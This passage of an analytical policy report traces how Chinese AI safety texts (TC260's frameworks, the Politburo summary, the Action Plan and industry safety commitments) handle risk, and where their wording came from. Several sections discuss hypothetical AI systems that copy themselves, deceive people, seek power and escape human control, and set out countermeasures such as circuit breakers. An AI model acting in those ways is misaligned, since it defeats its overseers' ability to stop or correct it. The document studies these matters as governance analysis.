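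Measure 5.1, in another part of the framework, is closer to the scientists' statement than some of the clause is. IDAIS wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. TC260 proposes registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" have reached a certain threshold, along with systems in particular industries. The combination of computing power and ability is fairly distinctive, but registration was not new in China. DLA Piper points out that regulators already required assessment and approval of all AI systems, so a threshold would have narrowed the requirement. The scientists also wanted registration to begin with training, before there was a product.

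Given the match, ideas from international research on AI risk had probably reached the drafters, most likely through Chinese scientists, but the evidence does not show that anyone copied the red lines. The differences help identify the sources behind companies' later statements. An executive who mentions self-awareness together with replication is more likely to have read the framework, while one who mentions deception or self-improvement has probably read the scientists' work.

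### What the countermeasures offer against it

The framework ends with a table that matches every risk to one or more of 21 technical countermeasures. TC260 matches clause 3.2.4(c) to only one, measure 4.2.4(b). Under this measure, AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient means of emergency management and control.

Such controls might help an electricity company shut down a misbehaving system on its own premises, but they would do little about an AI that had already copied itself to servers abroad. The measure also does not apply to an AI still in its developer's laboratory or to an ordinary consumer chatbot.

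The table supports only limited conclusions, because some of its other pairings make little sense. For failures of self-driving cars and medical systems, the committee lists only one measure, tracing the use of AI to prevent the manufacture of weapons. For the use of AI in cyberattacks, it proposes protecting the model itself from tampering. Under a third measure, developers should exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. This seems an obvious response to the weapons risk, but the committee pairs it with data poisoning and data leakage instead. The drafters seem to have filled in the table quickly, so the single entry beside clause 3.2.4(c) may reflect haste as much as indifference.

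Several provisions elsewhere bear on the danger without naming it:

- **Alignment:** developers should devise "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", methods of making a model's behaviour follow human values, so that "value and ethical risks are controllable".
- **Reversion:** developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version.
- **Explainability:** researchers should study transparency and error correction in AI decisions, to prevent harm from decisions nobody intended.
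- **Human control:** users in key sectors should make sure that AI works under human authorisation and "remain subject to human control".

The guideline on alignment comes closest to addressing clause 3.2.4(c). The clause is formally an ethical risk, so developers could read the guideline as covering it. But the same sentence of the guideline begins with bias in models and the quality of training data, and the drafters were probably thinking of offensive or discriminatory output. Reverting to an earlier version works only while the operators still decide which version runs. The closing table lists explainability research under inherent risks, while the clause is among the ethical risks of application, so the table does not match the clause with one of the more relevant measures.

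TC260 also moved the duty of human control from developers, where the Global AI Governance Initiative had placed it, to users such as ministries, utilities and hospitals. Its ten guidelines for developers contain no equivalent duty. The accompanying advice is to keep a manual procedure ready in case of an accident. A hospital can do this, but it cannot retrain a model that has begun to resist its instructions.

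The guidelines also do not tell developers when to stop work on a model that has become too dangerous. Zhipu had promised to stop work on such a model when it signed the Seoul commitments four months earlier, which was more than the state's technical committee asked for.

### Entries that Western lists usually lack

Most of the 26 entries, but not all, would be familiar to a reader who knows Western frameworks on AI risk. In clause 3.1.3(c), TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. It does not name the United States, though American controls on advanced chips are the obvious example. TC260 lists this among the inherent risks of AI systems, although it arises from foreign trade policy rather than from the technology itself. In response, TC260 calls for open-source sharing, more diverse suppliers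 and joint development of chips and software. It also tells Chinese developers to respect export controls when they provide models abroad.

The framework mentions ideological security in only two words, in clause 3.2.1(a), between national security and ethical risks. In party usage, the term means protecting official doctrine against rival ideas. DLA Piper takes the framework to encourage companies to screen training data and output for material that conflicts with socialist ideology or could mobilise the public. The English text does not mention socialism, so the firm is probably reading it together with China's existing content rules. This is reasonable because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Ideological security therefore has more regulation behind it than clause 3.2.4(c) does.

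Clause 3.2.3(b) is devoted to cognitive warfare, meaning an adversary's attempts to change what a population believes. TC260 is concerned about fake news and videos, extremist propaganda, interference in other countries' affairs, and automated accounts that gain "discourse power", the ability to set the terms in which people discuss an issue. Western governments also worry about disinformation and foreign interference, but they are less likely to describe the problem as a form of warfare or to count changes in "public values" among the dangers of AI.

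### What a company could easily repeat

The data risks would be the easiest for a company to reuse, because any large developer already has staff who deal with privacy, copyright and leaks, and customers who ask about them. Hallucination is similar, since a company that admits the problem can then advertise its latest improvement. Labelling AI-generated content also suits companies. In measure 5.2, TC260 calls for explicit labels, which users can see, and implicit ones, which are embedded in the file, and an engineering team can add both without changing the model. These subjects are so common worldwide that a company's use of them reveals very little about where it found them.

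Other entries affect companies' interests more directly. Video platforms earn money from the personalised feeds that the drafters blame for information cocoons. Developers selling AI as a way to save labour have little reason to discuss risks to the social order. Compliance departments in Beijing deal with ideological security routinely, but it is awkward to advertise to customers in Europe. The entry on export restrictions might suit a Chinese chip maker looking for domestic buyers, but embarrass a company that still hopes to buy American chips.

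Clause 3.2.4(c) is probably the most awkward for a company to repeat. Doing so suggests that the company's own products might one day compete with people for control, and the framework lists almost no measures that the company could claim to have taken in response. A company could much more comfortably promise "controllable" AI, which commits it to nothing in particular. The clause's more specific wording would therefore be better evidence than "controllable" that a company had engaged with this part of the text, though an executive might also use it for political reasons.

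## The Politburo session, the Action Plan and the revised framework, April to September 2025

Framework 1.0 listed AI escaping human control last among its 26 entries. At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. The Action Plan, issued by China's diplomats in July, repeated his sentence but did not mention loss of control. TC260's revised framework made preventing loss of control a governing principle in September.

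### The Politburo session of 25 April

The Politburo met on 25 April 2025 to study "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, its first study session on the technology since October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Party officials prepare these lectures closely. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, writes that preparations for one in 2013 took more than three months, and that a lecturer may go through three dress rehearsals. A session therefore usually publicizes views the leader already holds. The contributor suspects that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had attracted the leadership's attention by early 2025, prompted this one.

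Most of the official summary is about development. In the side-by-side text of CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, Xi's remarks take up six paragraphs. Only one of them is about risk, and it is two sentences long in Chinese. The other five cover China's progress and remaining weaknesses, basic research and high-end chips, the use of AI in industry, funding and talent, and cooperation with other countries. The headline stresses self-reliance, applications and "healthy and orderly" development.

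Xi used "controllable" in two senses. He wanted chips and basic software to be *zizhu kekong*, meaning free of problematic foreign dependence. Three paragraphs later, he wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates *zizhu kekong* as "autonomously controllable", which an English reader could easily mistake for a comment on AI safety.

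In the paragraph on risk, Xi said that AI brings 前所未有 opportunities for development and 前所未遇 risks and challenges. English versions translate both terms as "unprecedented", but the first means "never existed before" and the second means "never encountered before". According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the government had never before used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which China (2025) resubmitted to a UN panel on science and technology, described the risks as "hard to foresee" (难以预知). Both wordings convey that the risks are serious without identifying a specific danger.

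The phrase 前所未遇 is unusual enough that an executive who used it about AI after April 2025 was probably following the summary. The English word "unprecedented" is too common to be evidence of borrowing.

Xi also told officials to speed up work on laws and ethical standards, and to build a system for "technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). AI Safety in China calls this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document. It is more specific than the Third Plenum's promise, nine months earlier, of a system for supervising AI safety. But the summary does not specify what officials would monitor. It mentions neither generative AI nor artificial general intelligence, and an "emergency" could be anything from a large data leak to an AI escaping human control.

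The phrase may have come from experts who worry about catastrophic risk. The ChinaTalk contributor compares it with documents that the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had circulated at the Paris AI summit that February. One of the association's aims was to set early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The wording is similar, but "early warning" and "emergency response" are also ordinary terms in disaster management. Xue Lan of Tsinghua lectured the Politburo on that subject in 2019, so Xi's drafters could have written the phrase without having read about AI thresholds.

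The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" dates from 2017 and was already routine by the time of the session. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had used it ten days earlier in an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal. AI Safety in China takes this as a hint of concern about loss of control. A phrase that old is weak evidence of such concern, especially as Chen was also writing about rivalry between states and foreign attempts to hold back latecomers.

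Xi's last paragraph describes AI as a possible "international public good", a phrase that Singer traces to the scientists' Venice statement. The ChinaTalk contributor finds some influence plausible but points out two differences. The scientists called AI *safety* a public good, because reducing the danger helps everyone, whereas Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself. Xi also said "international" (国际) rather than "global" (全球), a distinction missing from Xinhua's English report.

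### The Action Plan of 26 July

China published the Action Plan at WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the same day that CAICT launched the revised Safety Commitments. The plan's drafters took much of the preamble from earlier texts. In Xinhua's Chinese text, the opening statement that AI is a new field of human development follows the 2023 Initiative almost word for word, and Xi's April sentence on opportunities and risks appears verbatim. The Chinese text also repeats his description of AI as something that "can be" an international public good, but the English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), omits "can" and calls AI a public good.

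In April, Xi had used three terms to describe acceptable AI, but the preamble uses four: safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. The list of four comes from the Initiative, as quoted in CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). A company that uses all four terms is therefore more likely to be following the diplomatic texts than the Politburo summary.

The Action Plan does not repeat Xi's phrase about monitoring, warning and response. "Emergency response" in its English version looks like a repetition, but the Chinese terms differ. Xi said 应急响应, while the Action Plan uses 应急处置, roughly "emergency handling".

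The plan has six principles and thirteen points. "Aligning with development goals" is the third principle, and "ensuring safety and controllability" is the fourth. A commentary in China Daily (2025) puts the development principle at the centre of the plan, and most of the thirteen points support that reading, since they deal with computing infrastructure, data, energy, standards, public services and help for developing countries. Safety comes up in several of them, for example in a proposal for countries to recognise each other's safety tests, but only point 10 is about the governance of AI safety.

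Point 10 asks governments and others to:

- assess risks promptly and devise specific responses
- build a safety governance framework that has wide support
- explore managing AI by category and grade, and set up a system for testing its risks
- share information about threats and prepare to handle emergencies
- protect personal information and secure the data used in training
- spend more on research that makes AI explainable, transparent and safe
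- explore ways of tracing AI services, to prevent "misuse and abuse" (误用、滥用)

These procedures address risks that the Action Plan leaves largely unspecified. It does not explain what would count as an emergency or which systems belong in the highest grade. Few of the procedures were new. The 2023 Initiative had already called for risk testing and for management by category and grade, and Framework 1.0 included both, along with tracing. Point 10 mostly offers other countries measures that Chinese officials had proposed before, without the list of risks that TC260 had attached to them.

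The Chinese text does not use the word *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") in any of its three senses. It also omits weapons of mass destruction and the Initiative's formula that AI must always remain under human control. Xi had announced that formula less than two years earlier, so the omission is unlikely to mean that officials had abandoned it. The drafters were appealing to governments that often want access to AI more than protection from it, and a warning about losing control of AI might have made the offer less attractive.

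Chinese companies could therefore borrow the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" from the Action Plan, but the plan contained no language about an AI escaping human control. An executive who raised that danger at the 2025 conference had drawn on another source.

### What TC260 changed in Framework 2.0

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. China Daily reported that CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre, drafted it with research institutes and companies. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the preface, where the drafters explain that progress in AI had been "beyond expectation". They mention models with much stronger reasoning and small open-source models that make capable AI far easier to deploy.

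#### Loss of control as a principle

The new governing principle combines trustworthy application with preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, writes in a commentary that the principle guards against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. He reads "loss of control" in the escape sense, whereas Version 1.0 used the phrase only in the operational sense.

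TC260 also rewrote the entry on AI escaping human control. The behaviour it describes is the same as in 2024, but the drafters now say they cannot rule out that it might begin with a sudden "leap" in intelligence that exceeds expectations. The passage Jiang quotes still contains nothing about deception. The leap is the closest the drafters come to self-improvement, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety's red lines, but they do not say that the AI would cause the leap.

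The entry on the danger of a machine seizing power also moved to a different category. Jiang reports it among the new "derivative" risks, which concern effects on society as a whole, rather than among the application risks. The derivative risks also include falling demand for labour and the electricity consumption of data centres.

A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. TC260 wants controls at critical stages of an AI system so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". In version 1.0, it gave a comparable duty only to users in key sectors, such as utilities and hospitals. The sentence Sheehan and Singer quote from the appendix has no such restriction, so developers can reasonably read it as applying to them.

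For "extreme situations", TC260 recommends "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, while one-click control lets an operator stop it by hand. Both resemble the stop button that Zhang Jun called for in 2023. They address the danger more directly than the emergency controls in version 1.0, and could halt a program that had started placing absurd orders on a stock exchange. Like those controls, they would not stop a copy of the program on a server that nobody knew about.

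#### Weapons knowledge and open-source models

Version 1.0 treated weapons as a matter of people misusing dual-use technology. In Framework 2.0, TC260 describes the danger as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" and explains how the knowledge gets into an AI. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents and using them to compose an answer. Terrorists could exploit both to learn how to design, make and use such weapons. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

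One countermeasure is to exclude sensitive material from training data. TC260 also recommended this in 2024, but Sheehan and Singer now list it under the weapons risk, where it makes more sense than under data leakage. The measure is incomplete, because a model might still retrieve a dangerous document that was not in its training data.

TC260 had also warned in 2024 that developers who reuse a model can inherit its flaws. Framework 2.0 applies this warning to open-source models, whose defects could spread to every product built on them, and adds that such models could make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that determine how the model behaves. They find the response unsatisfying, since TC260 proposes only a stronger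 assessment of how flaws spread. Such an assessment would not stop a criminal from downloading a sound model and retraining it.

Chinese diplomats had presented open source quite differently in July. The Action Plan proposed cross-border open-source communities and the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology, with safety guidelines as one part of the scheme. The two positions are compatible, but the Action Plan contains no warning about malicious models.

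#### Derivative risks

Framework 2.0 adds a third category, derivative risks, to the inherent and application risks of version 1.0. This category covers the wider consequences of using AI on a large scale. Version 1.0 already included some of this material, such as the warning that AI could upset attitudes to employment, childbirth and education, which it classed as an ethical risk.

The passage on employment is much more direct than before. TC260 predicts that as capital, technology and data gain importance, labour will lose value and demand for "traditional labor" will fall markedly. It describes this as a change in the forces and relations of production, Marxist terms that few foreign companies would use. A Chinese executive who used those terms to warn about unemployment would probably be drawing on an official text or a party education, while a general remark that AI will replace jobs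 could have any source.

Other entries in the branch deal with disorderly construction of computing centres, which uses up electricity, land and water, and with emotional dependence on AI products that imitate people. TC260 also worries that people who rely on AI will lose the capacity to study, research and create independently. The entry on computing centres clearly overlaps with point 7 of the Action Plan, which calls for common standards on the electricity and water that AI consumes.

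#### Grading and the life cycle

The 2023 Initiative had called for managing AI by category and grade, and Framework 1.0 had applied the idea to AI systems. TC260 now proposes grading their risks as well, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The same language model might rank low when a restaurant uses it to write menus, and much higher when a grid operator lets it manage substations across a province. Sheehan and Singer find the grading system rather general and "a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 leaves each industry's regulators to adapt it.

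Alibaba had published a similar idea five months earlier, on 17 April 2025, when it released the safety chapter of a report written with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under the industry ministry. According to AI Safety in China, Alibaba assigns risk levels by industry, ethical sensitivity, technical features and audience, and uses them to decide how much oversight a system needs. Industry is close to TC260's second factor, and audience size could correspond to the third.

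Alibaba's scheme predates Framework 2.0 and could have influenced it, because TC260 acknowledges Alibaba as a contributor. But the European Union already had a law with four risk levels, and the Initiative had called for grading in 2023, so the idea of grading by risk did not start with Alibaba.

TC260 also reorganised its safety guidelines by stage, from research through deployment and operation to use. The 2024 version had separate advice for developers, service providers and users. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the 2025 version. Developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a system, deployers should check third-party tools for weaknesses, and operators should keep logs and watermark the system's output. A company could turn much of this into a checklist more easily than it could the general advice of version 1.0.

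### When each phrase first appeared

The table gives the earliest appearance among the state texts discussed so far. An earlier use elsewhere is possible in every case.

| Phrase or idea | First appearance | Later texts that use it |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" | July 2017, State Council plan | Politburo summaries of October 2018 and April 2025 |
| "Always under human control" | September 2021, ethical norms | Initiative, October 2023 |
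| "Stop button" | July 2023, Zhang Jun at the UN | None; one-click control is a similar idea |
| Safety, reliability, controllability and fairness | October 2023, Initiative | Shanghai Declaration, July 2024; Action Plan, July 2025 |
| Managing AI by category and grade (分类分级管理) | October 2023, Initiative | Framework 1.0; Action Plan; Framework 2.0, which sets out three factors and five risk levels |
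| AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | September 2024, Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
| "Unprecedented risks and challenges" (前所未遇风险挑战) | 25 April 2025, Politburo summary | Action Plan |
| "Technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" | 25 April 2025, Politburo summary | Not in the Action Plan |
| AI as an "international public good" | 25 April 2025, Politburo summary | Action Plan |
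| Preventing loss of control as a governing principle (escape sense) | 15 September 2025, Framework 2.0 | |
| "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" (weapons sense) | 15 September 2025, Framework 2.0 | |
| Derivative risks as a separate branch | 15 September 2025, Framework 2.0 | |
| "Circuit breakers" and "one-click control" | 15 September 2025, Framework 2.0 | |

TC260 introduced every new phrase about loss of control, while the Politburo summary supplied phrases about the seriousness of AI risk in general. If companies were simply repeating the most politically senior source, they would have talked much more about unprecedented challenges than about escape. Company language that resembles TC260's lower-ranking text would suggest that the speakers had followed the technical work or knew the experts who did it.

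### Foreign audiences or domestic ones

Analysts disagree about the intended audience of these texts. This matters because a company has more reason to act on a text that prepares for future regulation than on one meant for diplomats.

Four days after the Action Plan's release, Fu, China's ambassador to the UN, wrote to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Fu 2025, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*). Fu described the plan as a further step in carrying out the UN's Global Digital Compact. Point 13 encourages AI companies from different countries to exchange experience and cooperate on ethics and safety, but the plan imposes no obligations on them.

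The Politburo summary is mainly for Chinese officials. Even its paragraph on international cooperation is guidance for them on what China should do for countries of the Global South.

The main disagreement is about Framework 2.0. TC260 published it in Chinese and English, and says in it that one aim of version 1.0 was to build consensus among governments. Geopolitechs notes that the drafters want to advance global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, Lin (2025) promoted the document to English-speaking readers of the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* as a guideline for global cooperation. Hong argues that its provisions on labelling AI-generated content match American and European practice and show China's willingness to cooperate.

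Sheehan and Singer concede much of this but still judge the framework to be mainly domestic. TC260 had already turned the first version into Chinese standards, and it soon began work on a standard for grading. Chinese diplomats took a separate proposal to the UN General Assembly later that month, a vague "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" that urged other countries to spread AI through their economies as China was doing. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, similarly places Framework 2.0 under China's national policy and the Action Plan under its international policy.

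The wording further supports the domestic reading. Chinese diplomats launched the Action Plan at an international conference and sent it to every UN member, but it does not mention machines escaping human control. Those warnings appear in a technical document that the CAC released at a domestic cybersecurity event. If they were mainly a performance for foreigners, the Action Plan would have been the obvious place for them.

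The Action Plan was aimed mainly at developing countries, but Western AI safety researchers were likely to read the official English version of the framework. Its warning about extreme risk could have been meant for them as well as for Chinese engineers. It is still more plausible that the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience, because diplomacy would not easily explain the effort TC260 put into grading and life-cycle guidance.

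### Extreme risk and binding rules

A text written for domestic readers can still misrepresent what regulators care about most. Hong regards the attention to extreme risk as one of the most important changes in Framework 2.0, because it brought existential dangers into policy discussion. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calls the move from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap". The CAC published his commentary on its website, which suggests the regulator wanted readers to notice the change.

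But China's binding rules have addressed other concerns, above all politically sensitive content. Sheehan and Singer treat privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns in those rules, and do not expect the emphasis on content to change. Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and grading individual systems does not show which risks the leadership considers most urgent. The next rules also concerned everyday products. For example, the 2026 measures on AI services that imitate human interaction correspond to the framework's warning about emotional dependence.

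Alibaba's safety chapter of April 2025 reflects those incentives. Alibaba describes staff attacking its own models to find weaknesses, filters that screen questions and answers, and prepared responses to common queries. AI Safety in China found that most of these measures were for complying with Chinese regulations and standards, and that the chapter did not discuss catastrophic risks. At the time, the only official standards document with much discussion of AI and biological weapons was Framework 1.0, which was not binding.

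Chinese regulators may have reasons other than indifference for not writing binding rules on extreme risk. Geopolitechs argues that after regulating generative AI, the CAC had become wary of new binding law in general and was using TC260's frameworks to keep its influence. Officials would also find it much harder to check compliance with such rules than to check whether a video has a label. They would need reliable tests before they could require a company to prove that its model cannot escape control, and Sheehan and Singer describe such testing as immature everywhere and less advanced in China than in the United States.

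ChinaTalk's contributor was also sceptical, but because the Third Plenum's promise seemed to have produced little by the spring of 2025 beyond a new association that mainly talked to foreigners. Sheehan and Singer were somewhat more hopeful in October 2025. They thought Beijing still gave development more weight than risk, in words and in practice, but that the work on specific countermeasures might be giving substance to what had been mostly symbolic language.

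The evidence to September 2025 fits their cautious view. Extreme risk had become a legitimate subject for Chinese standards experts and appeared in a document that companies had practical reasons to read, but companies were not yet legally required to address it. That autumn, Chinese developers had to label their AI-generated content, while installing a circuit breaker was voluntary.

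## The safety commitments companies signed, December 2024 and July 2025

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a voluntary pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The state institute CAICT organised it through the AIIA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls it the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had taken on AI safety. The pledge is also the closest thing to a company version of TC260's Framework 1.0, since both cover the safety of AI models in general and were released fifteen weeks apart.

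### The signatories

The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) gives legal names, some of them translated so literally that a reader could miss the best-known companies. "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" is MiniMax, and "Beijing Zero One Everything" is 01.AI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Under their familiar names, the 17 are:

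- **Language-model start-ups:** DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI
- **Large technology groups:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent
- **Older AI companies:** Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- **Telecoms and security:** China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and 360

The most notable company that did not sign is Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, lists it with DeepSeek as a start-up whose reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1. StepFun, another model developer, did not sign either, but its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, in which Chinese and Western scientists warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. The absence of a company's signature is therefore poor evidence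 that its leaders are unconcerned about safety.

Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that year's WAIC: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026.

### The six commitments beside Framework 1.0

No commitment reproduces a clause of the framework. The table sets each one beside the nearest material in TC260's text.

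| Commitment of December 2024 | Nearest material in Framework 1.0 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint a safety lead and team, define risk baselines, manage risk over the whole life cycle, take safety measures when releasing open-source models | Flaws passed on when developers reuse a model | Mostly absent |
| 2. Test models, including by simulated attack, before each release or update | Weak robustness; unreliable output; adversarial attack | Paraphrased |
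| 3. Detect data poisoning, encrypt operational data, protect trade secrets and privacy | Poisoning; leakage; leaks through improper use | Paraphrased, with shared terms |
| 4. Monitor software and hardware, run penetration tests, prepare for incidents | Defects and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure | Paraphrased |
| 5. Disclose what models can do, their limits and their risks | Guidelines for service providers; poor explainability | Paraphrased |
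| 6. Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI | Bias and discrimination; AI becoming uncontrollable in the future | Shared terms, different subject |

The companies' commitments match TC260's framework most closely on data, where both cover poisoned training material and trade secrets that leak through a model. But the companies made no promise about illegal data collection or careless annotation, which TC260 lists in the same group. Their infrastructure commitment leaves out the supply chain, and with it the framework's complaint about export restrictions. The testing commitment focuses on a model's understanding, reasoning and decisions, and on its use in industry, education, health care, finance and law. TC260 had also mentioned finance and medicine in its clause on operational loss of control, though these are obvious fields to choose.

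Under transparency, the companies promised to publish a model's capabilities and limits and to warn the public through documentation and service agreements. This commitment has two possible counterparts in the TC260 framework. One is explainability, which TC260 lists as a risk, but that concerns how a model reaches an answer, which is harder to provide than what the companies promised. The other is TC260's guidelines for service providers, which contain much the same advice as the commitment, including the use of service agreements for warnings.

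Most of the companies' commitments concern the framework's inherent risks. The companies said almost nothing about its application risks, such as crime, weapons, cyberattacks and cognitive warfare. They also left out ideological security, perhaps because they saw no point in promising to do what was already required of them.

The people who chose these measures seem to have known corporate security departments well. Encryption, access control, penetration tests and incident response were routine long before large language models, so any company with a competent security team could claim to have made a start. CAICT could also draw on its own earlier publications, including a 2022 AI safety framework and a 2024 risk governance report. It belongs to the industry ministry rather than the CAC, so its staff had little institutional reason to copy TC260's wording, and all six commitments could have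 been written without Framework 1.0.

### The party's wording in the preamble

The preamble is much closer to official language. The signatories promise to use "high-level safety and security measures to support high-quality development", which in the Chinese text of July 2025 is 以高水平安全保障高质量发展. The party leadership used exactly these words in the summary of its Central Economic Work Conference in December 2023, but paired them with a phrase about high-quality development promoting high-level security. The pledge omits that second phrase and presents security as a support for growth.

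Nobody in an engineering department is likely to have arrived at this set phrase independently.

The sentence on risk takes its wording from a diplomatic document, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The English text of the December pledge refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", as does the foreign ministry's translation of the Initiative. The Chinese text of the July version uses 难以预知 ("hard to foresee"), which also appears in the Initiative. The commitments and the Initiative also share the phrases "people-centred" and "AI for good".

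By July 2025 Xi had used the newer phrase about "unprecedented" (前所未遇) risks and challenges, and the Action Plan repeated it. CAICT released the revised pledge in the same city on the same day as the plan, but kept the 2023 wording. Even a state institute at a state conference did not automatically adopt Xi's latest wording.

The Chinese text of July 2025 also omits *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), the most familiar adjective in official usage, though it describes safety and reliability as aims of model testing.

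### What the drafters took from Seoul and what they left

Singer argues that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Zhipu and others had signed in Seoul in May 2024, directly inspired the Chinese pledge. He points to some identical wording and a shared set of promises: to attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about the models' capabilities and limits, build internal structures for safety, and use frontier AI to help solve large social problems. The combination of promises is more distinctive than any one of them, and the timing is consistent with his argument. CAICT also knew the foreign material well. When it asked signatories in early 2025 to report their progress, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the two companies will handle dangerous capabilities.

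The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlights the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks a company cannot sufficiently reduce. The Chinese pledge lacks this promise and Seoul's thresholds for intolerable risk. Instead, each company defines "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese wording of July 2025 is 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, roughly "baselines that suit actual needs". In security work, a baseline is usually a minimum standard that a product must meet. No commitment specifies what a company should do with a model that fails to meet its baseline, and none mentions halting development.

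Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer should already have decided whether this risk is intolerable, and it must not deploy the model if it cannot reduce the danger. The Chinese pledge calls for a team to assess the problem, a written process for responding and a public notice, but a developer that has these could release the model without breaking any promise.

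CAICT's January 2026 report also omits thresholds when it describes the Seoul text. It summarises the commitments in one line, as a promise by 20 developers to complete specified tests before release.

Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show support for AI, after an earlier crackdown had done lasting damage to technology companies. That is plausible, though it better explains why CAICT would leave red lines out than why companies would refuse them. At least some Chinese developers were willing to accept thresholds. Singer counts one Chinese signatory at the Seoul summit, and Concordia AI counted three by early 2025. Singer also reports that the organisers approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and that their absence was not necessarily due to lack of interest.

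The Chinese pledge contains fuller promises on data and infrastructure than the Seoul commitments do. It also contains a specific promise on open-source releases, where Chinese developers are especially competitive.

### From "uncontrollable elements" to "abuse"

CAICT presented the revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at WAIC on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and CCID, another institute tied to the industry ministry. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes, launched the framework. Concordia AI found the first five commitments unchanged. The drafters rewrote the sixth and added a seventh, on international cooperation, public education and closing the "intelligence divide" between those who can use AI and those who cannot.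 These are the themes of the Action Plan, so the addition brought the pledge closer to Chinese diplomacy.

The English version is worded more for foreign readers than the Chinese. The Chinese version describes self-discipline as the key to earning the trust of society (社会信任), while the English describes it as a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community".

The sixth commitment changed most:

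| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to study or prevent | "Potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" | Abuse (滥用) |
| Where | Frontier applications, such as agents and embodied AI | "Frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios" |
| Source of the danger | The system | The people who use it |

The July wording is certain in Chinese, where 滥用 occurs twice. The December wording is less certain, because "uncontrollable" in the English version could stand for 不可控 ("not controllable") or 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control"). Still, the change is unlikely to be an accident of translation, because the English of the first five commitments is nearly the same in both versions, and Concordia AI, whose staff work from the Chinese, also reports that agents and embodied AI no longer appear.

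"Uncontrollable elements" probably meant loss of control in the operational sense. The phrase follows bias and discrimination in a list of faults, and the examples are systems that act. An office agent might delete the wrong files, or a warehouse robot might keep moving when a worker steps in front of it. The phrase could also cover an agent that copies itself to another server, but nothing else in the commitment points to an AI escaping human control. The change removed the signatories' only promise to study whether their systems might get out of control at all, though that promise had never clearly warned about escape.

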